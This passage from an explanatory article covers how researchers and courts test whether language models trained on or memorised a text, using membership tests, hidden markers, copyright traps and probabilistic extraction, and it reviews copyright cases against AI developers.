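Averaging over several pairs makes training easier to detect. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the average difference between an inserted document and its partner was about 0.71 times the standard deviation of these differences. Chance can easily hide a difference of that size in a single pair. With 13 pairs, the standard deviation of the average is smaller by a factor of √13, or about 3.6, so the expected difference is about 2.6 times that standard deviation. This gives an 80% chance of detecting training at a false positive rate of 5%.

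A court might reasonably want a false positive rate lower than one in 20. By the same calculation, a rate of one in 1,000 would require about 31 pairs. The number also depends on the reference model. When Banaei and colleagues used an earlier public checkpoint instead of the nearly perfect reference, they needed 87 pairs for a rate of one in 20, and a rate of one in 1,000 would take more than 200. Even these numbers are manageable for a newspaper, which has thousands of articles.

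Finding suitable texts to compare with the articles is harder. Adding more articles reduces random error but doesn't correct a systematic difference between the two groups, so the test gives the wrong answer with greater statistical confidence. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 scientific papers that they had never inserted into the training data with posts from a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. If the Courier compares its published articles with unpublished drafts, a larger collection won't remove the effect of other sites quoting the published versions.

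### Markers drawn at random

The newspaper can avoid the problem by creating its own comparison texts before publication. Suppose the Courier prepares 1,000 variants of a meaningless code, draws one at random, and hides it in the article's web page where readers won't see it. After the developer releases a model, the newspaper measures the model's loss on all 1,000 codes. If the published code has the lowest loss, the p-value is 1 in 1,000.

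The calculation needs no reference models. In any finished model, only one of the codes can rank first, leaving ties aside. If the model never trained on the published code, the newspaper's draw had no effect on the model, so the chance that the draw picked the top-ranked code is 1 in 1,000. More generally, if the newspaper accepts any rank up to *k* among *N* variants:

false positive rate ≤ *k* / *N*

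Zhang and colleagues require the draw to be uniform and independent of everything else in the training data. A meaningless code meets the independence condition better than a sentence does, because nobody has a reason to discuss it. The newspaper should also be able to prove that it made the draw before the model existed, for example by publishing a hash of the code and the full list in a public log. If the newspaper marks 5,000 articles, it must report all the results, since about five codes would rank first by chance.

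The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if the code was not in the training data, not the probability that the developer is innocent. If a test detects only 10% of the codes that were in the data and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, a positive result multiplies the odds that the code was in the data by 100. This raises a prior probability of 5% to about 84%, not 99.9%.

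The marker also identifies a version of the text, so what the test can show depends on how the 40 sites copied the article. If they copied the code too, a positive result would show that at least one of the 41 pages was in the data. If they copied only the visible words, the test would not detect a developer who trained on the copies but not on the Courier's page.

### Copyright traps and deduplication

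A valid test is useful only if the model has memorized the marker. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) measured how much repetition this takes. Mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to catch copyists, and copyright traps apply the same idea to text. Meeus and colleagues generated nonsense passages, inserted them in thousands of out-of-copyright books, and had the books added to the training data of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion weights trained on 3 trillion tokens. Each trap appeared in only one book, up to 1,000 times, and the model was trained on each book twice. The table gives the AUC of the ratio test.

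| Length of the trap | 1 repetition | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 50 tokens | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 100 tokens | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Even the best result is a long way from a p-value of 1 in 1,000. An AUC of 0.75 means that a random alternative scores higher than the true trap a quarter of the time, so among 1,000 variants the true one would on average rank around 250th. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the owner would need to combine roughly 18 different traps, each repeated 1,000 times, for an 80% chance of reaching that p-value. A novelist couldn't insert that much nonsense in a book, but a newspaper could hide it across thousands of web pages. Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a web crawler collected a trap hidden in this way. Traps made of more surprising text were easier to detect, with AUCs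 of around 0.8 for the most surprising.

Developers often remove duplicates from their data, which can defeat the method. Meeus and colleagues report that most deduplication compares whole documents, so it leaves in place a trap that appears in many different articles. Deduplicating individual passages would reduce 1,000 repetitions to one, where the test is close to guessing, but it takes a lot of computation on a large corpus. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes "fuzzy" traps, whose repetitions differ slightly, so software that looks for exact repeats would miss them.

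Whole-document deduplication could still remove most copies of the flood article. If the developer's software detects the 40 copies and keeps only one page, the model would train on the article once instead of 41 times. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the detection rate fell from about 79% with eight copies of a paper to 6% with one. The copies with the most added text around the article would probably be the ones to survive, since they look least like duplicates.

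*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports better figures for SIGIL, a system of hidden markers, but they come from 36,000 simulated trials based on assumptions drawn from earlier research. Nobody had yet tested the system on a real language model. In the simulations, the overall AUC was 0.892 and stayed above 0.86 when the developer paraphrased everything. In one configuration, a positive result favoured membership by 73 to 1. CroissantLLM's results are a reason to wait for a test on a real model before relying on these figures.

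Owners can also watermark the wording itself. Software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two lists and slightly favours words from one. A model trained on enough of this text may favour the same words, and the key's owner can calculate how unlikely that would be by chance. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected the watermark when as little as 5% of the training text carried it. An owner's text could realistically make up that share of a small finetuning set, but no newspaper supplies 5% of a pre-training corpus.

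All of these methods require preparation. The flood article went online without a marker, and adding one now would help only with models trained later. For text already in circulation, Zhang and colleagues accept one other kind of proof, which is getting the model to reproduce a long passage.

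## Measuring how much of a work a model can reproduce

The Courier can give a model the opening of its flood article and see whether the model continues it word for word. A long, exact continuation is strong evidence that the text was in the training data, because a model is very unlikely to get dozens of tokens right in a row by chance. But a single attempt is a crude test, because chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, so the same opening can produce an exact copy once and different text the next time. Researchers therefore calculate how likely the model is to produce the exact copy.

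### The probability of a passage

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, introduced the calculation. The investigator splits a passage in two, gives the model the first part, and multiplies the probabilities that the model assigns to the *n* tokens of the true second part:

probability of an exact copy = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

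Here *p*₁ is the probability of the first token after the opening, *p*₂ the probability of the next token once the correct first one is in place, and so on. The model doesn't have to generate anything. It reads the whole passage once, and software looks up the probability of each correct token. If the probability of a copy is *p*, then:

chance of at least one copy in *m* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*

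With a probability of 0.9 for every token, it takes about 134 attempts to have an even chance of one exact copy of a 50-token continuation. Small changes in the token probabilities have a huge effect:

| Probability of each token | Probability of all 50 | Attempts for an even chance of one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 61% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 134 |
| 0.8 | 0.0014% | About 49,000 |
| 0.5 | About 1 in 10^15 | About 8 × 10^14 |

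Cooper and colleagues (2025) used this calculation to measure how much of whole books models with public weights could reproduce. They took the first 100 tokens of a book, using the first 50 as the opening and the next 50 as the continuation, then moved ten characters forward and repeated this to the end. *The Great Gatsby* gives about 27,000 overlapping passages. They counted a continuation as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires a typical probability of about 87% per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that lie in at least one extracted continuation.

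The more than 3,000 experiments took 394 days of processor time, or roughly three hours each. A newspaper article is far shorter than a book and should take less time to test, so the Courier could feasibly run the test on any model whose weights it can download.

### Other ways to get the same words

A model can repeat a text it never trained on if the text is in the prompt. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg et al., 2026) reports that Olmo 2 32B Instruct, when asked to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 that were not in it, reproduced both groups at the same rate. The Courier must therefore prompt the model with only the opening of the text. It must also make sure the model can't look the text up, which is easy if the Courier runs the model on its own computer without a web connection.

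Predictable wording is harder to rule out as the reason a model reproduces a passage. The same team gave Olmo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 passages from articles dated after its training data ended. They had the model generate the most likely token at each step.

| Length of the exact continuation | Reproduced, passages in the training data | False positive rate |
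|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

At 10 tokens, false positives could account for about a quarter of the apparent successes. At 50 tokens there are almost none, and the one later passage the model reproduced turned out to be in the training data. The 14 words in the flood answer are much closer in length to the 10-token passages, although the bakery sentence is less predictable than average Wikipedia text.

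Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a test. The investigator calculates the probability of the disputed passage and of *N* control passages that the model can't have trained on:

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (*N* + 1)

If the Courier used passages from 999 articles published after the model's training, and none scored as high as the passage from the flood article, the p-value would be 1 in 1,000. The formula works like the ranking of random codes, but it is less well justified here. The newspaper draws the codes itself, but it has to assume that the later articles resemble the flood article in everything that affects the score except membership, and that assumption failed in WikiMIA.

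In the 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues also tested Llama models on four books published after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the 0.1% threshold. In one novel, the highest-scoring of about 62,000 passages had a probability of roughly 1 in 10 quadrillion, 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold. A difference in style between older and newer books is very unlikely to account for a gap that large.

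In a deletion experiment by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, models completed passages they had never seen in full, which is a possible objection to inferring that a model trained on the text it reproduces. Cooper and colleagues reply that a model has effectively trained on a text if it trained on a near-duplicate. By that definition, most of those completions are correct detections, because few remained after partial matches were also removed from the training data. But if a court asks whether one exact version of an article was in the data, a near-duplicate can lead to the wrong answer.

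### Where the words came from

When other websites quote a book, text extracted from a model is just as strong evidence that the model trained on those words, but weaker evidence of which document they came from. Microsoft reports that it did not train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books. When Cooper and colleagues tested it on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, they could still extract text from four small parts of the book. These were famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama, which Phi 4 had probably learned from other sources. The researchers therefore claim only that the passages they extract were in the training data, not that the whole book was.

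Small differences between versions of a text can help identify which copy a model learned from. The Harry Potter text that the researchers recovered from Llama 3.1 70B contained a line about Hagrid and a motorbike that differed from their reference copy. That copy came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta used to train its Llama models. The model's version matched editions printed before 2004, so it had evidently learned the line from some other copy. Similarly, if the model reproduced a misprint from the Courier's page that all 40 copying sites had corrected, the misprint would point to the newspaper's own page as the source.

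### Some books almost whole, most hardly at all

Ten of the 14 models in the 2025 study were trained on Books3, including Pythia and all the Llama models. Qwen's developer has not disclosed whether it used the collection. The table shows the coverage of seven books for five of the models.

| Book | Pythia 12B | Llama 1 65B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Phi 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 1.5% | 73.6% | 88.8% | 26.9% | 8.7% |
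| *The Hobbit* | 0.1% | 19.8% | 68.7% | 10.6% | 1.4% |
| *The Alchemist* | 0.7% | 11.9% | 49.1% | 5.8% | 1.0% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 0.9% | 8.4% | 14.3% | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 0.3% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| *The Beautiful Struggle* | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the 200 books had results closer to the last two rows than the first two. Very low figures can overstate how much of an author's own writing a model has memorised, because the only extracted text may be the copyright notice.

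Results for one work can't be assumed to hold for another by the same author, as with Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* and *The Beautiful Struggle*. Memorisation is also uneven within a book. Much of what Llama 3.1 70B had memorised of *We Were Eight Years in Power* was in one essay, "The Case for Reparations". Starting from the essay's first sentence, the researchers recovered about 10,000 words almost exactly, roughly the first two-thirds of the essay.

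An average across books doesn't show how much memorisation varies from one book to another. When Cooper and colleagues tested random passages from across Books3 on 13 models, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest average, at about 0.6%. Yet the same model had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. In a collection of 1,000 equally long books, an average of 0.6% could mean that a model can reproduce six books in full and nothing from the others, or 0.6% of every book. The difference would matter a great deal to the six books' authors. Whether the model's weights are legally a copy of those books is a separate question.

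The 200 books can't provide a reliable average either. The researchers chose half of them at random and the rest by hand, including many bestsellers. Very popular books were the most heavily memorised, probably because the web contains many copies and quotations of them. But Llama 3.1 70B memorised much more than earlier Llama models of similar size that had also trained on Books3, and the researchers doubt that a modest number of duplicates fully explains the difference.

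### Copies with small changes

Exact matching misses a passage if the model consistently adds a space after a dash. There are too many nearly identical continuations for an investigator to add up all their probabilities. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion continuations differ from a 50-token passage in at most two places. An investigator could instead generate many continuations and count the close matches, but a reliable estimate near the 0.1% threshold takes about 100,000 continuations per passage.

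Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, reduced the cost to that of about 20 generated continuations. Their method has four steps:

1. Give the model the opening and keep the 20 most probable partial continuations.
2. Extend each one with its 40 likeliest next tokens, which gives up to 800 candidates, and keep the best 20 again.
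3. Repeat this until the continuations are 50 tokens long, then keep all of the final candidates.
4. Select the candidates within five edits of the true text, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token, and add up their probabilities.

The total is a lower bound, because the search may have discarded other close copies. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14% chance of producing an exact copy and at least a 72% chance of producing a close one.

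The method also found passages that exact matching had missed. On 10,000 Wikipedia passages from Olmo 2 32B's training data, the share that counted as extracted rose from 1.42% to 2.57%, while results for later Wikipedia text stayed near zero. For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, it added 1,606 passages. The model could never have produced 1,289 of them exactly, because the sampling rule allows only the 40 most likely tokens at each step. The model's versions typically differed from the originals in spacing, spelling or punctuation.

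Allowing five edits in 50 tokens would help the Courier if the copying sites had reformatted its article. It wouldn't detect a paraphrase, which changes more of the wording than that.

### When the model doesn't reproduce the text

A model's failure to reproduce an article is not evidence that the article was missing from its training data. *The Beautiful Struggle* was in the training data of ten models, and the 2025 study extracted none of the book from any of them. The result also depends on the method. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when Cooper and colleagues lengthened the opening from 50 to 800 tokens. The Courier couldn't do the same with a short news article, because 800 tokens might be the whole text.

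Commercial models have safeguards that can prevent them from reproducing works. However, *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, January 2026) reported recovering long passages of some books despite these safeguards.

A model can have memorised a passage that nobody will ever see it produce. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues compared four books from Books3 with later books by the same authors. They compared *The Hunger Games* with its 2025 prequel, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, after removing quotations from older works such as Poe's "The Raven". The highest probability of the model producing any remaining passage from the later book became the threshold for counting passages from the earlier one as memorised. For Llama 3.1 70B, these thresholds ranged from 10^−27 to 10^−21, far below the 0.1% used in the 2025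 study.

By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, compared with the 10.1% in the table above. But 100,000 attempts per passage would give a 95% chance of exactly reproducing each passage in only 12.3% of the book. For a passage with a 10^−21 probability of being reproduced in one attempt, the same chance of success would require about 3 × 10^21 attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

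The higher figure is less certain than the lower one because each threshold depends on a single later book, and another book might have contained a higher-scoring passage. There is also no estimate of the false positive rate for this comparison. Still, raising the threshold 100,000-fold reduces the memorised share of *The Da Vinci Code* only to 55.6%, so most of the result doesn't depend on the exact threshold. Even this more sensitive method found almost no memorised text in the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, although it was also in the training data.

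A model may also have learned about a book without being able to reproduce its text. The 2025 study found no copied text in Llama 3.1 70B's continuation of the first paragraph of *Sandman Slim*, but the continuation named the book's main character and another character, Mason Faim. The model could have learned those names from the novel or from reviews of it, and measuring reproduced text can't show which.

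## Using the evidence in copyright disputes

Copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy it, with exceptions. If the Courier sues the developer of the flood model, it will therefore have to prove that it owns the article and that the article was copied, not just that the model learned from it. The newspaper can complain about a copy in the training data, in the model's weights or in the answer. In each case the developer can reply that an exception, such as fair use in the United States, permits the copying.

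| What is in dispute | Evidence that bears on it | What the court still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A copy in the training data | Download records, emails and testimony; a phrase search of the data; a long extracted passage | Whether an exception permits the copy |
| A copy in the weights | Extraction, with the exact prompts and the number of attempts | Whether weights that can produce a text count as a copy of it |
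| A copy in the answer | The saved exchange, the article, and a log of anything the system retrieved | Whether the shared words are original enough for protection |
| An exception | How the developer obtained the text, opt-out notices, licences, sales figures | How much weight each fact deserves |

The table omits membership tests because nobody outside the company knows how often they give wrong results on a commercial model. A weak result could still help the newspaper's lawyers decide which records to demand.

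The 40 copies matter less here than they do for influence scores. Copyright protects the article wherever it appears, so a developer that took the text from a copying site still copied the Courier's work. The newspaper also doesn't have to prove that removing its page would have changed the answer, since an unchanged answer is no defence to a claim that the developer downloaded the article.

A bigger problem is that the match is so short. In *Infopaq* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that copying 11 consecutive words from a newspaper article can infringe copyright if the words express the author's own intellectual creation. The bakery sentence, which follows the water through the town, has some chance of passing that test, while the stock phrase about police and higher ground has very little. An American court might well regard 14 words as too few to matter. Copyright protects the way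 a writer expresses facts but not the facts themselves, so it doesn't cover the news of the crack in the flood wall, even if only the Courier's reporter uncovered it. An influence score that traced this fact to the newspaper might support a payment under a licensing deal, but not a claim of infringement.

### How the developer got the text

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the company behind the Claude models over books it had collected for training. Anthropic's own records and admissions established that it had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, and had separately bought and scanned printed ones, so the authors didn't need to infer anything from Claude's behaviour. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, as was scanning the bought ones, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to a settlement of at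 least $1.5 billion, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Most tracing methods try to detect training, on which Anthropic had won. The settlement was over the pirated copies, which no test of the model's weights could have distinguished from bought ones.

Records also affected who could take part in the case. Alsup let the copyright owners of books from two pirate libraries sue as a group because the libraries' catalogues identified the books. He refused to do the same for the owners of books in Books3, which were harder to identify.

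Comparing texts can sometimes supply evidence that the records lack. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the start-up Ross had trained a legal search engine on questions and answers that a contractor wrote using headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. The headnotes and questions both drew on the same court opinions, so a question could resemble a headnote without being copied from it. Judge Stephanos Bibas compared all three and treated a question as strong evidence of copying if it looked more like the headnote than the opinion. He found that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes. A federal appeals court upheld the infringement ruling in September 2026, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026).

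The Courier's expert could use the same reasoning. If a council press release had already described the flood in similar words, the expert should check whether the model's sentence is closer to the release or to the article. The legal outcome may not carry over as easily. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the appeals judges stressed that their case was not about generative AI.

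American plaintiffs can also demand an opponent's relevant records through a process called discovery, which has given some of them access to training data that outside researchers lack. In the *New York Times*'s case against OpenAI, the newspaper's experts searched the company's training data on computers that OpenAI controlled. They had spent more than 150 hours searching by November 2024, when the newspaper's lawyers told the court that OpenAI engineers had accidentally erased programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the folder structure and file names, so the newspaper's lawyers couldn't use it to show where the company had used its articles. Investigators in that position should keep their own copies of search results wherever the court's confidentiality rules allow it.

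Discovery can also expose people who have nothing to do with the dispute. The news organisations wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles for real users, and the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that this invaded its users' privacy. Searching the training data would have been less intrusive, but it couldn't have shown how often ChatGPT reproduced the articles, because the training data doesn't record what the chatbot writes.

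Without records, a claim about training can fail before a court considers the legal question. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google in Budapest, alleging that Google had trained the models behind its Gemini chatbot on the publisher's articles and that the chatbot had reproduced them in its answers. The Hungarian court put four questions to the EU's Court of Justice, two of them about training. In November 2026, that court's adviser recommended declaring those two inadmissible (Szpunar, 2026, *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*). One reason was that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on the articles. The other was that training isn't an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use the publisher's special EU right covers.

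Szpunar did accept that the chatbot had presumably used the articles to answer questions, since Gemini retrieves news from the web. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) summarises his opinion on that part of the case as saying that a chatbot provider can infringe if its answers let readers skip the article or if it scrapes past a paywall, while facts remain free to use. The opinion doesn't bind the court, but it suggests that the Courier's editor should check for retrieval early, because a log of the chatbot fetching the article could support a claim even if the newspaper can't prove one about training.

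### Why tracing can't decide fair use

American courts weigh four factors to decide whether a use is fair: its purpose and character, the nature of the work, the amount used, and the effect on the market for the work. Tracing can provide evidence on some of these factors. A phrase search can show that the developer used a whole article, and extraction can show that readers could get much of it from the model. Measurement can't show how a judge should balance those facts against the purpose of the use.

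In many American cases the parties don't dispute membership. Lemley and Cooper observe that defendants in the training cases concede that their training data contained copies, and argue that the copying was fair use. A better membership test would have changed little in *Kadrey v. Meta*, where authors sued over the Llama models. Even with prompts designed to make Llama repeat its training data, experts couldn't get it to produce more than 50 words from any of the authors' books. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, largely because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books.

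Chhabria nevertheless thought that other authors might win with better evidence of market dilution, in which AI-generated books flood the market and reduce sales of human ones. Alsup, ruling in the same week, rejected a similar argument and compared it to complaining that schools teach children to write. Influence scores can't resolve this disagreement, because under the dilution theory an AI-generated thriller can harm a novelist even if it resembles none of the novelist's books and would have been the same had the model not been trained on them.

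The parties also draw different conclusions from the same copying. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, argues that developers copy works only to analyse them, not for anyone to read. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, replies that training has no transformative purpose and that developers can buy licences in an existing market. It also argues that knowingly using pirated sources should weigh heavily against fair use. A provenance record could establish where a developer obtained its books, but the court would still have to decide how much that matters.

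The relevant EU exception covers text and data mining, the automated analysis of texts for patterns. It requires lawful access to the work, and outside scientific research it doesn't apply if the owner has reserved the right in an appropriate way, such as a machine-readable notice on a website. The Courier may have blocked crawlers from its own site, while a site hosting one of the 40 copies left the article open to anyone. The developer would probably rely on the copying site's settings, and the newspaper would reply that the site had no right to offer the article. To argue either position, they need to know which page the crawler collected. A record or a search with web addresses can establish this, but a test of the finished model usually can't.

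### Songs in the weights

German judges have relied much more directly on what models produce. GEMA, a society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, and the Munich Regional Court decided the case in November 2025. ChatGPT had reproduced lyrics in response to simple prompts. The court compared these answers with the lyrics in the training data and ruled out coincidence because the texts were too long and complex. It concluded that the models themselves contained copies. The ruling was under appeal as of August 2026, according to *GEMA v Suno*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows.

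The same court went further in July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, whose software generates music. GEMA chose only six works. Complete Music Update, a music industry publication, calls this a tactic to keep the burden of evidence manageable. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, nobody disputed that Suno had trained on the songs, so the court had to decide whether they remained in the model.

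GEMA's staff and lawyers entered a song's original lyrics, its title and a musical style, without describing the melody, harmony or rhythm. They repeated the same prompt until the software produced music close to the original. This took 176 attempts for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 for "Big in Japan", and between 4 and 14 for each of the other songs, according to PPC Land's account of the judgment. Because GEMA supplied the lyrics, the test would be no evidence that the model had memorized them, but it was a more reasonable test for the melodies, which GEMA had left out.

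A single success in 176 attempts suggests a rate of roughly 0.6%, though one success is too few to estimate it precisely. Cooper and colleagues set the threshold for extracting a 50-token passage at 0.1%, so by that standard the song was not especially hard to extract. The comparison is loose because they required an exact copy, while the Munich judges asked whether a listener would recognise the original. The judges made the musical comparison themselves and refused Suno's requests for expert evidence. This kind of test would be stronger with a control, in which the tester enters lyrics from songs published after training, using the same number of attempts, and counts how often the software happens to produce something close to their melodies.

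The court held that Suno had copied the works by storing the model on servers in Germany. It compared the weights to MP3 and JPEG files, which also discard details of the original but keep enough to reproduce it closely. It rejected the text and data mining exception because keeping a work in the weights goes beyond analysing it, and because Suno had obtained the recordings by getting around YouTube's technical protection. The court also expected Suno to show where it had obtained each work and whether the source carried any restrictions, so GEMA did not have to reconstruct the company's data collection from outside.

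Suno had trained its model in the United States, so the judges also applied American fair use law, and found against the company. They distinguished *Bartz* and *Kadrey* because neither case involved outputs that closely resembled the plaintiffs' works. Suno could still appeal as of 7 September, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), from a journalists' union branch in London.

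The English High Court reached a different result in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* in November 2025. Getty, which licenses photographs, had sued over the image generator Stable Diffusion, and the court held that the model was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's pictures. The judges in London and Munich had very different evidence before them, though PPC Land presents the London ruling as a technical finding opposite to Munich's and The Freelance calls the two rulings directly contradictory. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that both sides in London agreed that Stable Diffusion's weights stored no visual information from the training images. Burges Salmon, another law firm, adds that Getty never argued that the model stored copies. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy anyway, because making its weights in the UK would have infringed copyright.

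The English ruling therefore gives courts little guidance on models that reproduce a work nearly word for word. It is more useful as an example of how missing evidence can hurt a claimant. Getty dropped its claim over training during the trial because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in the UK. It also dropped its claim over outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced them. The judge accepted that Stability had used some Getty pictures for training, but Law360's *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case* reports that she made no finding on how many, for lack of evidence.

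Getty received permission to appeal on whether a model must store a copy of a work to count as an infringing copy. The Court of Appeal is due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins, extraction could become less important in England, because a claim over an imported model might succeed without proof that the model still contained the work.

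### Must the text be easy to get out?

No American court has yet decided whether a model is a copy of a work it has memorised. The answer matters most for open models. If Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of a novel, anyone who distributes the weights may be distributing the novel, even if no user ever asks for it. The US Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object that holds a work in a stable form, from which people can perceive or reproduce the work, with the help of a machine if necessary. A model's weights could therefore count as a copy even though people need a computer to get the novel out of them, as they do with a hard drive.

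Lemley and Cooper find the statute and the earlier cases largely unhelpful. They think the most likely result under current law is that courts will look at how a model works in practice and find a copy of a work only if it is easy to extract. They consider this result unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law. Lemley discloses that he has represented the defendants in some of the cases they discuss, including *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, and that he had no clients as of July 2026.

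Some limit of this kind seems necessary, because a language model assigns a probability to almost any text, including articles that nobody has written yet, and a court can't treat every possible output as a copy. Cooper and colleagues' most sensitive method also counts some passages as memorised even though no user could realistically obtain them, and holding a developer liable for those would protect very little. Under Lemley and Cooper's test, Llama 3.1 70B would probably contain a copy of the first Harry Potter book, which it can reproduce from just a few opening words, but not of *The Beautiful Struggle*.

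In the Suno ruling, the Munich court considered whether the model contained a copy separately from how easily a user could extract it, whereas Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to combine the two questions. The judges found copies of all six works in the model, including the one that took 176 prompts. They gave the number of attempts some weight when considering a different right. GEMA had argued that Suno made the songs available for people to access whenever they chose, and the court rejected this because a person who may need 176 attempts can't choose when the song appears. GEMA then won under a broader right of communication to the public.

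The test would also be hard to apply, because ease of extraction depends on much more than the model's weights. If a developer adds a filter that blocks the Courier's wording, extracting it through the chatbot becomes harder, although the model has not changed. The length of the opening text also matters, as the results for *Beloved* showed. A court that adopted the test would have to specify who is extracting the text, what access they have and how much of the work they start with. Something can also be a copy even when it is hard to access. An encrypted film on a disc, for example, is still a copy even if few people have the key.

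In earlier work with the law professor James Grimmelmann, Cooper defined memorisation as covering any near-exact copy of a substantial part of a work that someone could reconstruct from the model by any means, however difficult. That definition fits the technology better, but applying it strictly would make developers responsible for copies of little practical importance. Courts could instead treat the difficulty of reconstruction as a reason to award less money, because a text that almost never appears does little harm to sales. They have less freedom to do this where the law sets a minimum payment for each work.

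Whichever test a court adopts, the Courier would need to report how it obtained the bakery sentence, including every failed attempt. The *New York Times* faced this issue early in its own case, when it filed 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing its articles almost word for word. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and had fed the model parts of the articles. Both sides could have argued more usefully about how likely the model was to produce each passage, but outsiders couldn't calculate that for a closed model.

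### The New York cases

The dispute over these examples is now part of a larger proceeding. In April 2025, about a dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, from news organisations, authors and others, were brought together before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In September 2026, the parties asked Stein to decide the main question by summary judgment: whether training on the plaintiffs' works was fair use. A judge can grant summary judgment without a trial when the important facts aren't in dispute. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November. Stein hadn't ruled by mid-November.

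The US government supports the developers. It argues that training on copyrighted texts shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. Library associations and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil-liberties group, also back fair use. The other side includes publishers, record companies, the Writers Guilds and PEN America. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supports neither side. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, the foundation thinks training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not.

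If Stein adopted that view, whether an answer infringed would depend on whether its text was memorised or retrieved. A newspaper couldn't tell which from a screenshot alone, so the logs of what ChatGPT retrieved would become some of the most valuable evidence in the case.

Even if the publishers won, identifying the infringed works would be a large task. Rijo puts the number of works at issue at 10.8 million, and the news organisations want damages for each article. American law normally sets a minimum of $750 for each infringed work if the owner registered it in time. If all 10.8 million counted separately, the total would be at least $8.1 billion, although courts may count a whole newspaper issue as a single work. With this much money at stake, a membership test that wrongly flagged 1% of articles that were not in the training data would be unacceptable. Searching the training data itself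 would be far more reliable, if OpenAI still has all of it. OpenAI has acknowledged deleting two early collections of books in 2022, before any of these suits began.

### Disclosure without a lawsuit

Few owners can afford such a dispute. In a statement published by BusinessCloud, Getty said it had spent millions of pounds pursuing a single provider, and urged governments to adopt stronger transparency rules. The rules lawmakers have adopted or proposed differ mainly in whether a developer must describe its data in general or answer a question about a specific work.

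The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, using a template that the European Commission released in July 2025. They name large public datasets and describe other sources, such as licensed and synthetic data. For web pages they collected themselves, they list the top 10% of domains by amount of content scraped. Small and medium-sized companies list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

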